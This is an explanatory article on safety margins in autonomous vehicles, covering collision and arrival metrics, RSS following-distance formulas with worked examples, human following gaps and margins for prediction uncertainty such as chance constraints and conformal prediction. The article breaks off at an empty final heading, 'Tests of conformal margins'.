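# Safety margins in autonomous vehicles: how their size trades collisions against reaching the goal

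## What is a safety margin, and how is its effect measured?

An autonomous vehicle, such as a driverless car, drone or warehouse robot, uses its own sensors and software to drive or fly itself to a goal. Its safety margin is the extra distance or time it keeps beyond what it would need to avoid contact if everything went as predicted. The margin allows for errors and unexpected events, such as a laser scanner misjudging a distance by a few centimetres or a cyclist swerving. Too small a margin leads to collisions, but too large a margin makes the vehicle slow down, wait, take detours or never arrive, because it cannot drive through space it has to keep empty.

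### Where the margin enters

Most autonomous vehicles sense, predict, plan and act in a loop that repeats many times a second. A clear example is PDM-Lite, a rule-based planner that drives cars in the CARLA simulator and is described in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets* (Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues, 2024). PDM-Lite lays a path of evenly spaced points along the route and forecasts where other road users will be over the next two seconds, assuming that each keeps its present controls. It computes a target speed from the gap to whatever is ahead, then simulates the positions its own car (the "ego vehicle") would occupy at that speed. If the ego vehicle's outline overlaps the forecast outline of another vehicle, the planner sets the target speed to zero. Finally, it converts the path and speed into steering, throttle and brake.

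A margin can enter this loop in several places. An engineer can enlarge the outlines before the overlap test, so that a near miss counts as a hit. The Intelligent Driver Model, the formula behind PDM-Lite's target speed, also contains a margin, since its target gap is a fixed standstill distance plus the distance covered in a fixed number of seconds.

Robot planners often combine the robot's size and its safety margin into one clearance distance. *Barrier-State-Based Safe Navigation in Complex Environments Using Look-Ahead Safety Corridors* (Wei, Li and Zhang, 2026) treats a simulated robot as a single point that must stay at least a set clearance from every obstacle. The clearance is the sum of the robot's radius, a chosen margin and an upper bound on errors in the obstacle map. The robot has a radius of 0.28 metres and a margin of 0.10 metres, so its centre must stay at least 0.38 metres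 away, plus the allowance for map error. The radius is not part of the margin, because the robot would need that space even if every prediction were correct.

A margin can also limit a car's speed. Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Perception Simplex*, designed a backup system that brakes a car when its main software misses an obstacle. They subtract a margin from the distance at which the backup can reliably detect an obstacle, and the car must be able to stop within what remains. A larger margin therefore means a lower top speed. Bansal and colleagues also note that if the sensors place an obstacle closer than it is, the car gains extra margin and only drives worse. If they place it farther away, the error reduces the margin, so the designers require a strict bound on errors in this direction.

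### Metres and seconds, limits and penalties

The static margin is the part that stays the same whatever the speed, and the dynamic margin is the part that grows with speed or changes with the situation. Ma, Khan and Cremers (2024), in *MA-DV2F*, use both in a controller for groups of simulated vehicles. Each vehicle starts to steer away from an obstacle once the gap between them falls below

margin = r_c + |v|,

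where r_c is a static 1.5 metres and |v| is the vehicle's speed in metres per second, read as metres. In effect the dynamic part is one second of travel. At the default speed of 2.5 metres per second the margin is 4 metres. Between two moving vehicles the formula adds both speeds, which gives 6.5 metres if both travel at the default speed.

Margins for cars are often expressed in seconds. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second, 40 metres behind another. Its headway, the time it would take to cover the gap at its present speed, is 2 seconds. Its time to collision (TTC) is the time until contact if both cars keep their present velocities, so it depends on the difference between their speeds. If the car ahead is also travelling at 20 metres per second, the TTC is infinite. If the car ahead is travelling at 15, the TTC is 8 seconds. A margin in seconds is dynamic because the distance it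 requires changes with speed. A headway of 2 seconds is 40 metres at 20 metres per second but only 10 metres at 5 metres per second. TTC is also used to evaluate driving afterwards. According to *Sequence of Expert* (2025), nuPlan, a benchmark that tests planners on recorded city drives, gives credit for keeping TTC within a bound.

A controller can treat the margin as a hard limit, which the car may not cross, or as a soft penalty, which discourages crossing but allows it. Shu, Hong and Guo (2026) used a soft penalty in *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer*. They trained part of a neural-network planner for simulated cars with a penalty equal to the shortfall below a margin of 0.15 metres from the road edge and 0.5 metres from other road users. A plan that passes a parked car at 0.3 metres is penalised for the missing 0.2 metres, while one that passes at 0.6 metres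 is not penalised. Training weighs this penalty against others, so the network tends to keep its distance but is not guaranteed to. Separate explicit rules operate while the car drives, and one of them shortens the plan when the car is closing too fast on the vehicle ahead.

According to *SANDO* (2026), several planners with soft penalties perform well among moving obstacles but cannot formally guarantee safety. With hard limits, the vehicle must stop when every available movement would break the limit.

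A safety margin surrounds the things a vehicle must avoid, while a tolerance zone surrounds its goal and determines what counts as arriving. Wei and colleagues count a run as complete when the robot enters a circle of radius 0.35 metres around its goal. Ma and colleagues require a vehicle to stop within 0.25 metres of its target and face within about 11 degrees of the right direction. They also tested GCBF+, a neural-network controller whose own test pipeline ignores the final orientation. With ten vehicles and no obstacles, it succeeded 6% of the time when orientation counted and 90% when only position did, although the vehicles drove the same way in both cases. The two zones can also conflict, because a vehicle whose target lies inside another vehicle's margin will hesitate to go there.

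### Counting collisions and arrivals

*GCBF+* (2024) defines three measures that much of the work on groups of vehicles now uses. The safe rate is the share of vehicles that never collide, whether or not they arrive, so if 15 out of 100 touch something at any point, the safe rate is 85%. The reach rate is the share that arrive at their targets, whether or not they collide on the way. The success rate is the share that arrive without colliding.

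The success rate, the share of vehicles that arrive without colliding, can't be calculated from the collision-free rate and the arrival rate alone. Suppose that out of 100 vehicles, 90 never collide and 95 arrive. If the five that fail to arrive are all among the ten that collide, 90 vehicles succeed. If none of them are, 15 vehicles fail and 85 succeed. In general, the success rate is at most the smaller of the two rates and at least their sum minus 100%.

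The example assumes that a vehicle can continue after a collision, which many simulators don't allow. In *VectorWorld* (2026), for instance, a run ends when the vehicle collides, leaves its route, completes the route or runs out of time. Under such rules, every vehicle that reaches its goal counts as a success, so the reach rate equals the success rate.

A run that ends because time has run out is a timeout. Wei and colleagues allow 60 seconds. CARLA allows longer, but it also ends a run if the car takes no action for 180 seconds, according to *Tuning the feedback controller gains* (2024). The time limit can change which controller has the higher success rate. Ma and colleagues compared their controller with a neural network that they had trained on its outputs but allowed to drive faster. Early in the runs the network had the higher success rate, because its vehicles arrived sooner. Later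 the slower controller had the higher rate, as the faster vehicles ran into trouble.

Progress is how far or how fast a vehicle advances towards its goal. Measuring it distinguishes a vehicle that almost arrived from one that hardly moved. nuPlan compares the distance a vehicle covers along its route with the distance an expert driver covers. According to *Driving is a Game* (2025), a planner that makes less than 20% of the expert's progress fails the test outright.

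Benchmarks often combine progress and safety into one score, which determines how much each counts. CARLA's driving score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty factor that shrinks with every infraction. If each collision multiplies the factor by 0.6, a car that has one collision in every quarter of its route scores 100% × 0.6⁴, or about 13%, for finishing. If it parks at the halfway point, after two collisions, it scores 50% × 0.6², or 18%. Zimmerlin and colleagues identified this reward for stopping early as a design flaw. A later version of the CARLA leaderboard changed the penalty so that finishing scores higher than stopping early, according to *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026).

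The competition that Shu and colleagues entered used a harsher penalty. An at-fault collision or driving off the road reduced a scene's score to zero, and otherwise the score was progress relative to a human driver. On 3,625 validation scenes, a basic set of safeguards cut the number of scenes with such an incident from 103 to 90. But the average score fell from 0.936 to 0.924, because the safeguards held some cars at a standstill and these dropped behind the human driver. On the competition's 1,000 hidden test scenes, the same safeguards raised the average score from 0.9205 to 0.9711, so even the direction of the effect depended on the choice of scenes.

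*Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) defines an at-fault collision in that competition's simulator as contact at the front or side of the ego vehicle. A car that stops unnecessarily and is hit from behind is therefore not counted as at fault.

### Why the success rate is not enough

Wei and colleagues tested four planners on 25 simulated courses with fixed obstacles and 25 with moving ones. The simplest planner searches for a path on a grid and follows it. The second adds a barrier, a feedback term that pushes the robot away from obstacles more strongly as it gets closer to them. The other two combine the barrier with a map of the free space, one covering a single region around the robot and the other a corridor along the path ahead.

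| Planner | Obstacles | Successes (of 25) | Collisions | Deadlocks | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path search only | Fixed | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Path search and barrier | Fixed | 10 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Barrier with one free region | Fixed | 21 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Barrier with corridor | Fixed | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Path search only | Moving | 4 | 21 | 0 | 0 |
| Path search and barrier | Moving | 23 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
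| Barrier with one free region | Moving | 23 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Barrier with corridor | Moving | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The planners in the first two rows both succeeded in 40% of their runs, and their successful runs took almost the same time on average, 31.2 and 32.0 seconds. The path follower crashed in every run that it failed, so its safe rate was also 40%. The barrier planner never crashed, which gave it a safe rate of 100%, but it got stuck 12 times and ran out of time 3 times. ("Deadlock" here means that one robot got stuck, though the word more often describes several vehicles that each wait for another.) An engineer therefore can't tell from the success rate alone whether a robot needs more caution or less.

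These are small numbers from a single simulator, and the comparison is between planners with and without a barrier, not between two sizes of margin. The same barrier planner reached the goal in 23 of the 25 courses with moving obstacles, so the results don't show that barriers generally get robots stuck.

*Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions Guided Distributed Collision-avoidance Multi-agent Control* (2023) calls the success rate the better metric because safety and goal-reaching always trade off and the success rate measures both at once. This is a good reason to use it for ranking controllers, since a vehicle that never leaves its parking space can have a perfect safe rate. But the success rate is less useful for finding out what is wrong with a controller, because it combines the two kinds of failure. Bae, Han and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem with household robots, and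 in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation* they report the share of arrivals that were free of collisions. For the 100 vehicles above, that share would lie between 85/95 and 90/95, or roughly 89% to 95%.

The success rate also doesn't reflect how severe an infraction is. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) makes this point about Bench2Drive, a set of short CARLA routes. As Zimmerlin and colleagues explain, any infraction makes a route a failure, so scraping a bumper lowers the success rate as much as killing a pedestrian.

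### Two ways to fail

Bansal and colleagues simulate a car that must get past a stationary vehicle in its path without touching it. They sort the runs into three outcomes, which keeps the two kinds of failure separate.

| Outcome | Safety requirement | Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Violated | Violated |
| Safe stop | Met | Violated |
| Safe pass | Met | Met |

The table has no row for a car that hits the obstacle and then drives on to its destination. Ma and colleagues would count that car towards the reach rate, whereas Bansal and colleagues treat the collision as the end of the mission. Their software also separates the mission from safety. A mission layer does the ordinary driving, and a safety layer checks it and brakes when the mission layer has missed an obstacle that threatens a collision. The safety layer has no destination, so when it takes over, the best it can do is stop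 the car safely. Stopping is the right result if the car would otherwise have crashed, but it is a failure if the car could have driven round the obstacle.

Ma and colleagues call a controller too aggressive if it drives vehicles to their targets but causes collisions, and too conservative if it keeps vehicles safe but leaves some stuck on the way. A high reach rate with a low safe rate suggests aggression, and they found that pattern in an older neural network. A high safe rate with a low reach rate does not always mean excessive caution. One search-based planner in their tests had this pattern because it found paths only for the easy vehicles and left the rest standing where they were.

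## How much room do braking and reaction time require?

Much of the space that a car keeps in front of it exists because the car can neither react nor stop instantly. Suppose a car travelling at speed v comes upon a stationary obstacle. For a short reaction time, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), it carries on at full speed while its sensors and software notice the obstacle and the brakes take hold. In that time it covers a distance of vρ. Then it brakes. If it loses b metres per second of speed every second, it stops after v/b seconds. Its average speed over that time is v/2, so it travels another v²/2b. Together,

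stopping distance = vρ + v²/2b.

Reaction distance doubles when speed doubles, but braking distance quadruples, because a faster car takes longer to stop and also travels faster while stopping. With a reaction time of ρ = 0.5 seconds and braking of b = 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of an emergency stop, the car needs 17.5 metres at 10 m/s and 60 metres at 20 m/s.

Driving instructors teach a simpler rule, which is to pass any fixed roadside point at least two seconds after the vehicle ahead. Like any fixed headway, this gap grows only in proportion to speed. For the car above, it equals the stopping distance at 12 m/s (about 43 km/h), and at any higher speed it is too short for the car to stop behind a stationary object.

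The two-second rule still works in ordinary traffic because the vehicle ahead also needs room to stop. If both vehicles travel at the same speed and brake equally hard, their braking distances cancel out. The follower then needs only vρ, the distance it covers before it reacts, so two seconds is ample. Two seconds may not be enough if the vehicle ahead brakes much harder than the follower can, or hits something and stops abruptly.

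The same arithmetic limits a car's speed when the distance is given. Wang, Li and Sifakis (2020), in *Safe and efficient collision avoidance control for autonomous vehicles*, prove that a car will not hit anything fixed or moving in the same direction if its braking distance never exceeds the free distance ahead. They also prove that the quickest way to cover that distance is to accelerate to the highest speed from which the car can still stop, and then brake. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s with 50 clear metres ahead, which accelerates at 2 m/s² and brakes at 4 m/s², can reach 14.1 m/s before braking. If it must stop with a 10-metre margin, it can reach only 13.2 m/s.

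### The RSS following distance

A formula that allows for the movement of the car ahead gives a gap between the two-second rule and the full stopping distance. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) published it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* as part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of driving rules they developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance systems. The formula assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes at a rate of up to b_max. The car behind does not respond for a time ρ, during which it may, at worst, be accelerating at a rate a. It then brakes at b_min or harder until it stops. The gap is safe if the cars do not collide under these conditions.

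Take two cars that are both travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². During the reaction time the rear car covers v_r·ρ = 10 metres at its original speed v_r, plus ½a·ρ² = 0.25 metres because it is accelerating. It is now travelling at v_r + ρa = 21 m/s, and it needs (v_r + ρa)²/2b_min = 55.1 metres to stop. The front car, starting at speed v_f, comes to rest after v_f²/2b_max = 25 metres. The rear car therefore travels 65.4 metres while the front car moves 25 metres out of its way, and the gap must be at least the difference, 40.4 metres:

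d_min = v_r·ρ + ½a·ρ² + (v_r + ρa)²/2b_min − v_f²/2b_max

If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero. The car would not need this gap if the vehicle ahead kept its speed, so the whole distance is a dynamic margin against sudden braking.

The derivation compares only where the two cars stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify this by assuming that the front car brakes harder than the rear one. After the moment their speeds match, the front car is always slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped.

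Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the formula for safe following distance can fail when the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 m/s and brakes at 8 m/s², while the front car is travelling at 20 m/s and brakes at 4 m/s². If the rear car takes 0.5 s to react and doesn't accelerate during that time, the formula gives 21.25 metres. But the rear car closes 23.5 metres on the front car before their speeds match, so it hits the front car while both are still moving. Koopman and colleagues add a second calculation for such cases and use the larger of the two distances.

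The following table gives the three distances at different speeds, with the braking and reaction values of the first example.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Two-second gap | RSS distance | RSS distance as headway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 17.5 m | 20 m | 14.1 m | 1.4 s |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 60 m | 40 m | 40.4 m | 2.0 s |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 127.5 m | 60 m | 79.1 m | 2.6 s |
| 40 m/s (144 km/h) | 220 m | 80 m | 130.4 m | 3.3 s |

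The RSS distance nearly equals the two-second gap at 20 m/s, but no fixed number of seconds matches the formula at every speed. The two cars brake at different rates in the formula, so their squared-speed terms do not cancel and the required headway rises with speed.

### How the assumptions set the distance

Speeds are fairly easy to measure, but the other four numbers are assumptions, and they have a large effect. Each row below changes one of them and keeps both cars at 20 m/s.

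| Assumption changed | Minimum distance | Headway |
|---|---|---|
| None (ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2, b_min = 4, b_max = 8 m/s²) | 40.4 m | 2.0 s |
| Rear car reacts in 1 s | 56.5 m | 2.8 s |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 22.0 m | 1.1 s |
| Rear car does not accelerate while reacting | 35.0 m | 1.8 s |
| Front car brakes at 12 m/s² | 48.7 m | 2.4 s |
| Front car can stop dead | 65.4 m | 3.3 s |

In this example, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds about 3.2 metres. A computer's reaction time varies. For *Safety Score*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues recorded 200 hours of driving by Level 4 cars, which drive themselves without human help under set conditions. The laser scanner delivered a new frame every 100 milliseconds. When the software took longer than that to process a frame, the whole system's response time rose much more steeply, because the late frame delayed the next one and every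 program that depended on it. The longest delays typically came in heavy traffic and near-accidents, so the average delay is a poor guide to the ρ a car needs.

The value of b_max is a guess at how hard the car ahead can brake. Intel's *Parameter Discussion*, a page of its RSS documentation, gives 4 and 8 m/s² as the rule of thumb in German driving schools for the weakest and strongest braking, but adds that modern cars can reach 12 m/s². If the car ahead brakes harder than b_max, the proof no longer holds. But a high b_max makes the car drive very defensively. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that with an infinite b_max, the car must treat every vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) gives the example of a vehicle that allows for race-car brakes on everything in front of it. It would be safe from rear-end collisions,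 but it would keep extremely long gaps and annoy other drivers.

The ego vehicle's weakest braking matters most, because ice can reduce it to almost nothing. Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum distance between two cars at 25 m/s. The distance is 40.5 metres if the ego vehicle can brake at 0.6 g or more (g is the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s²) and the lead car at no more than 1 g. It is 695 metres if the ego vehicle is on ice and can manage only 0.05 g while the lead car still has good grip. A 6% downhill gradient also lengthens the minimum distance, from 40 to about 48 metres in the example at 20 m/s, because it reduces both cars' braking by about 0.6 m/s².

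### Cars alongside and cars head-on

RSS also has a lateral rule for cars that are side by side. It assumes that both cars steer towards each other during the reaction time and then brake their sideways movement. The gap must leave them at least a small distance μ apart, to allow for slight wandering within their lanes. If both are initially driving straight ahead, with a reaction time of 0.6 seconds and sideways acceleration and braking of 1.5 m/s², each can drift 0.54 metres, so they need a gap of 1.08 metres plus μ.

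A situation counts as dangerous only if the gap is too short both lengthwise and sideways, so cars can travel side by side in adjacent lanes. The required response depends on which gap became unsafe last. If a neighbouring car drifts sideways towards the ego vehicle, both must stop closing the sideways gap. If the ego vehicle closes in on the car ahead in its lane, it must brake.

Cars approaching head-on need far more room, because their stopping distances add up instead of partly cancelling out. Two cars each travelling at 20 m/s, with the reaction time, acceleration and weaker braking of the first example, need about 131 metres. Under RSS, the car on the wrong side of the road must brake harder, because it can count on only gentler braking from the other car.

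### What RSS guarantees

When the gap falls below the minimum distance, the rear car may still accelerate during the reaction time ρ, at no more than a. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never runs into the car ahead. The gap is safe when the car sets off, the response prevents a collision whenever the gap becomes unsafe, and the car then continues from a safe gap. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed the lengthwise rule with KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about moving systems, and proved the rule optimal within its model.

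If every driver on a multi-lane road followed the RSS responses, there would be no collisions. For a single car among human drivers, RSS guarantees only that the car will not cause a collision. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give the example of a car surrounded by others on a motorway. It cannot prevent a neighbour from swerving into it, and could avoid such situations only by staying parked. The paper therefore models RSS on the duty of care in tort law, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others but does not require them to prevent every accident.

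The guarantee also depends on the physical assumptions, and Koopman and colleagues list ways they can fail. The lead car may hit a fallen boulder and stop faster than its brakes would allow, or slide backwards down an icy hill. The ego vehicle's brakes may overheat. A lead car may swerve out of the lane and reveal a much slower vehicle too close ahead. A car in a tight bend uses some of its tyre grip to turn, leaving less for braking. The formula also treats measured distances and speeds as exact, so sensor error needs a separate allowance.

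### How closely people follow

Human drivers often leave less room than the formula requires. *Distance-related behaviour on motorways* (2024), by the German insurers' accident research group UDV, used drone footage to compare the gaps in motorway traffic with the German rule of thumb of keeping half the speedometer reading in metres, or 1.8 seconds. On two-lane stretches, 28% of the gaps in the left-hand lane were shorter than one second, and roughly another third were between one and two seconds. In the right-hand lane, 23% were shorter than two seconds.

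At 30 m/s, a gap of one second is 30 metres. The RSS formula gives exactly this distance if the follower reacts in one second, does not accelerate in the meantime and brakes as hard as the car ahead, so the driver has no margin for a slower reaction or weaker braking.

Short gaps cause accidents. Keeping too little distance accounted for about 30% of the driving errors recorded on German motorways in 2022. But UDV found that short gaps were at least as common at comparison sites as at accident black spots. In the left-hand lane of three-lane roads, 52% of gaps were under two seconds at the comparison sites and 43% at the black spots, so gap length alone doesn't explain where accidents happen.

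Typical gaps in the United States are also shorter than the RSS distance in the first example. The Federal Highway Administration's *A Data-Driven Comparison of Car-Following Behaviors of Autonomous and Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) fitted the Intelligent Driver Model to small, large and automated vehicles. The time part of the model's target gap was 1.46 seconds for small vehicles, 1.87 seconds for large ones and 1.53 seconds for automated ones. Adding the fitted standstill distance of 3.6 metres gives a small vehicle at 20 m/s a target gap of about 33 metres. That is less than the 40 metres RSS requires if the follower brakes at 4 m/s², but more than the 22 metres it requires at 6 m/s². Whether typical drivers follow too closely therefore depends on how hard they are expected to brake.

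Drivers may also need less room than their reaction times suggest. Kesting and Treiber (2008), in *Calibrating Car-Following Models using Trajectory Data*, fitted two models to radar recordings of city traffic and then added an explicit reaction delay. The delay made almost no difference, and they concluded drivers make up for it by anticipating what the car ahead will do. A driver who sees brake lights three cars ahead can start braking earlier than the RSS formula assumes. But anticipation doesn't help when the car ahead brakes without warning, which is the case the formula covers.

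### Fitting the formula to drivers

Several researchers have chosen RSS parameters to match the way people drive or are taught to drive. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which analyses drone recordings of German motorways, uses ρ = 0.6 s, a = 5 m/s², b_min = 6 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², with b_min chosen to bring the following distance close to the half-the-speedometer rule. These values give 48 metres at 100 km/h and 69 metres at 130 km/h, compared with 50 and 65 metres under the rule.

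*SafeCast* (2025), a model that forecasts the movements of road users, estimates each road user's acceleration and braking limits from their recent movements and assumes a reaction time of 0.8 seconds on motorways. *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety* (2021) optimised the RSS parameters on everyday driving data from Los Angeles, including safe situations because dangerous ones are rare.

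Hassanin, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety*, changed the formula itself because they found it too conservative. They replaced the worst-case acceleration a with the car's actual acceleration a moment earlier, or zero if it was slowing down, and added a fixed standstill gap. In the example at 20 m/s, a car holding a steady speed would need 35 metres plus the standstill gap, instead of 40.4 metres.

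The researchers tested both versions on 6,146 car-following episodes recorded on Shanghai freeways, 223 of them near-crashes. The modified version kept smaller gaps and higher average speeds. In most of the near-crashes, it also kept the cars further from a collision than the human drivers had. With one of the two controllers tested, the mean of the shortest times to collision rose from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds. This comparison favours the automated car because the researchers picked episodes in which a human had come close to crashing.

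A formula that reproduces average human gaps also reproduces the average driver's willingness to take risks. *VLM-CASE* (2026) concludes from earlier calibration studies that average human values may be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in normal ones.

It is also unclear which drivers an autonomous vehicle should copy. *Automated-Truck Penetration Shapes Human Drivers' Car-Following Margins Near Motorway Ramps* (2026) reports a driving-simulator experiment in which people spent 18.1% of their following time at short gaps, rather than 28.5%, when more of the trucks around them were automated. Lasting differences between drivers were larger than this and every other effect in the experiment. Within a single drive, each person's desired gap varied more from one episode to the next than desired gaps differed between people.

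Koopman and colleagues propose instead to divide a car's operating conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry road or a hill with patches of ice, and to give each region its own braking limits and so its own minimum distance. The car would keep a gap of about 40 metres on a dry motorway and gaps of several hundred metres only on ice. An RSS proof could then cover the car's safety within each region, but not whether the car has correctly recognised which region it is in.

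## How much room does uncertainty add?

RSS treats measured positions and speeds as exact, but a car estimates them from noisy sensors and also has to predict where other road users will go. Part of the safety margin has to cover the errors in those estimates and predictions.

Suppose a car passes a parked van, and its sensors locate the van's side with an error whose standard deviation (its typical size) is 0.2 metres. Only errors that place the van farther away than it is can cause a collision. The table gives the chance that such an error exceeds the margin. The third column uses a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), and the last uses a Laplace distribution, which has the same standard deviation but heavier tails, so very large errors are more common.

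| Margin | Standard deviations | Gaussian errors | Laplace errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 m | 1 | 16% | 12% |
| 0.4 m | 2 | 2.3% | 3.0% |
| 0.6 m | 3 | 0.13% | 0.7% |
| 0.8 m | 4 | 0.003% | 0.17% |

With no margin, the chance of contact is 50%. If the errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the first 0.2 metres of margin reduces that chance by 34 percentage points, the second by 14, the third by 2 and the fourth by about 0.1, although each takes up the same width of road. Whether the later steps are worthwhile depends on how often the car takes the risk. A car that passes 1,000 parked vans a day at exactly the margin would touch about 23 a day with a margin of two standard deviations, about one a day with three and about one a month with four.

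With Laplace errors, the same car would still touch a van nearly twice a day with a margin of four standard deviations. Each extra standard deviation of margin removes only 76% of the remaining risk, whereas with Gaussian errors the fourth removes 98%. Heavy-tailed errors are a realistic worry, because detectors occasionally miss an object and drivers occasionally do something no forecast included.

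### Errors grow with time

Predictions become less accurate the further ahead they reach. If the standard deviation of another car's sideways position is 0.2 metres now and grows by 0.3 metres every second, it reaches 1.1 metres after three seconds. A margin of three standard deviations is then 3.3 metres, which nearly fills a 3.5-metre lane before counting the width of either car. A planner that kept this margin from every forecast position would often find no way through, which is one reason cautious vehicles get stuck.

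Measured errors can grow faster still. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, calibrated the errors of a trajectory predictor on nuScenes, a collection of recorded city drives. The radius they needed around each forecast position grew from about 1 metre at half a second ahead to about 27 metres at six seconds. That makes a circle about 54 metres across, which no planner could keep clear of on an ordinary street. A circle exaggerates the room needed, though, because most of the error in forecasting a car comes from misjudging its speed and lies along its lane.

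### Limiting the chance of a violation

A chance constraint limits the probability that the gap falls below a required distance, for example to 5% at any moment. If the error is Gaussian and its standard deviation is known, the planner adds 1.64 standard deviations to the required distance. For the car forecast three seconds ahead, this adds 1.8 metres.

The limit applies to each step separately. According to *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* (2025), the chance of at least one violation along a path is at most the sum of the chances at each step. For 30 steps at 5%, the sum is 150%, so the bound guarantees nothing. To hold the whole path to 5%, the planner can allow each step only 0.17%, which raises the margin from 1.64 to about 2.9 standard deviations, or from 1.8 to 3.2 metres. This margin is larger than necessary because errors at neighbouring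 steps tend to occur together.

The guarantee also depends on the forecast's probabilities being right. The survey *Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments (2026)* notes that planners built on filters such as the Kalman filter usually assume Gaussian errors, and that many neural-network predictors give no calibrated estimate of their uncertainty.

Febbraro, Rollo and colleagues (2026) tested safety margins for forecast errors in *Prediction-Error-Tightened MPC for Socially Compliant Crowd Navigation*. A simulated mobile robot had to pass a cube that moved at 0.3 metres per second with random accelerations, and the robot forecast the clearance up to 1.6 seconds ahead. The researchers designed each margin so that errors would exceed it at most 5% of the time. A Gaussian margin, computed from the last 20 errors, averaged 0.176 metres, but errors exceeded it 12.7% of the time.

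They also computed a margin from Markov's inequality, which holds whatever the shape of the distribution:

margin = √(mean squared error / 0.05)

With 20 past errors, the margin equals the square root of the sum of their squares, so it is never smaller than the largest error. It averaged 0.531 metres, three times the Gaussian margin. Errors exceeded it only 1.0% of the time, so it was safer than the design required, but it also took more room.

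The extra room reduced collisions and slowed the robot only slightly. In 300 pairs of runs with identical disturbances, the robot touched the cube in 30 runs without an error margin and in 4 runs with the Markov margin. It always reached its goal, and the mean travel time rose from 22.3 to 23.0 seconds with the margin. But the course contained only one obstacle, so the robot had plenty of space to go around it.

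Even the Markov margin failed when the cube began to accelerate randomly. The cube had moved predictably during a warm-up period, so the recorded errors were small. Errors in the longest forecasts then exceeded the margin in more than 99% of runs. A margin based on recent errors therefore gives little protection at the moment an obstacle changes its behaviour.

### Covering the worst case

A robust method replaces probabilities with a firm bound on how large an error can be. The planner computes every position an obstacle could occupy at each future moment, and together these regions form a tube over time. If the vehicle stays outside the tube, it cannot hit the obstacle as long as the bound holds. Planners can draw a similar tube around the vehicle's own path to allow for imperfect steering.

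The bound needs no assumption about how likely each error is, but the tube widens quickly. If a neighbouring car may accelerate sideways at up to 1 m/s², it can be 4.5 metres from its forecast position after three seconds, more than a lane's width in either direction. A tighter bound narrows the tube, but the guarantee fails whenever someone moves more sharply than the bound allows.

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees (2026)* compares worst-case and calibrated safety regions for industrial robots that work beside people. The worst-case model, from the safety standard ISO 13855, assumes a person can move at up to 2 metres per second, so the region to avoid grows by 2 metres in every direction each second. Regions calibrated on recorded human movements had a median volume 7.6 times smaller, and people left them in about 0.016% of cases. Only the version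 with Gaussian margins failed to meet the required limit on dangerous failures per hour.

### Margins taken from past errors

Conformal prediction, the method behind those smaller regions, sets the margin from past prediction errors. An engineer sorts the errors from n earlier cases from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (n + 1) × (1 − η), rounded up, where η is the accepted miss rate. With 150 past errors and a miss rate of 10%, the margin is the 136th smallest error. The next error has at least a 90% chance of falling within the margin, regardless of the error distribution or the predictor's quality. A poor predictor makes larger errors, so its margin is larger.

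A lower miss rate requires more data. The engineer needs at least 19 past cases for a 5% miss rate and at least 999 for a 0.1% miss rate. With fewer cases, the method returns an infinite margin.

The method assumes that the past cases and the new one are exchangeable, which means that they come from the same process and their order carries no information. A car calibrated in sunshine and driven in fog violates this assumption, so its coverage, the share of cases in which the calibrated set contains the right answer, can fall below its target. Long and colleagues showed this effect in an image-recognition test. They calibrated on clean pictures for 90% coverage and then added noise to the test pictures. Coverage was 87% at the mildest noise level and 50% at the strongest.

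The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. When Long and colleagues drew 1,000 calibration sets of 1,000 clean pictures each, coverage averaged 90.1%, but only 55% of the sets gave 90% or more. A company that calibrates its fleet once therefore has a nearly even chance of getting slightly less protection than it planned. Choosing a stricter position in the sorted list raised the share of calibration sets that gave at least 90% coverage from 55% to 90%, and made the prediction sets only slightly larger.

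Conformal margins can also cover a whole path at once, which avoids adding up the risks of separate steps. *JEPA-Shield (2026)* scores each past case by its largest scaled error over the planning period, so the margin holds at all moments at once with the chosen probability. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics (2026)* applies the same kind of calibration to the vehicle's own motion, using recorded differences between where a simple model predicted the vehicle would go and where it went.

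### Tests of conformal margins

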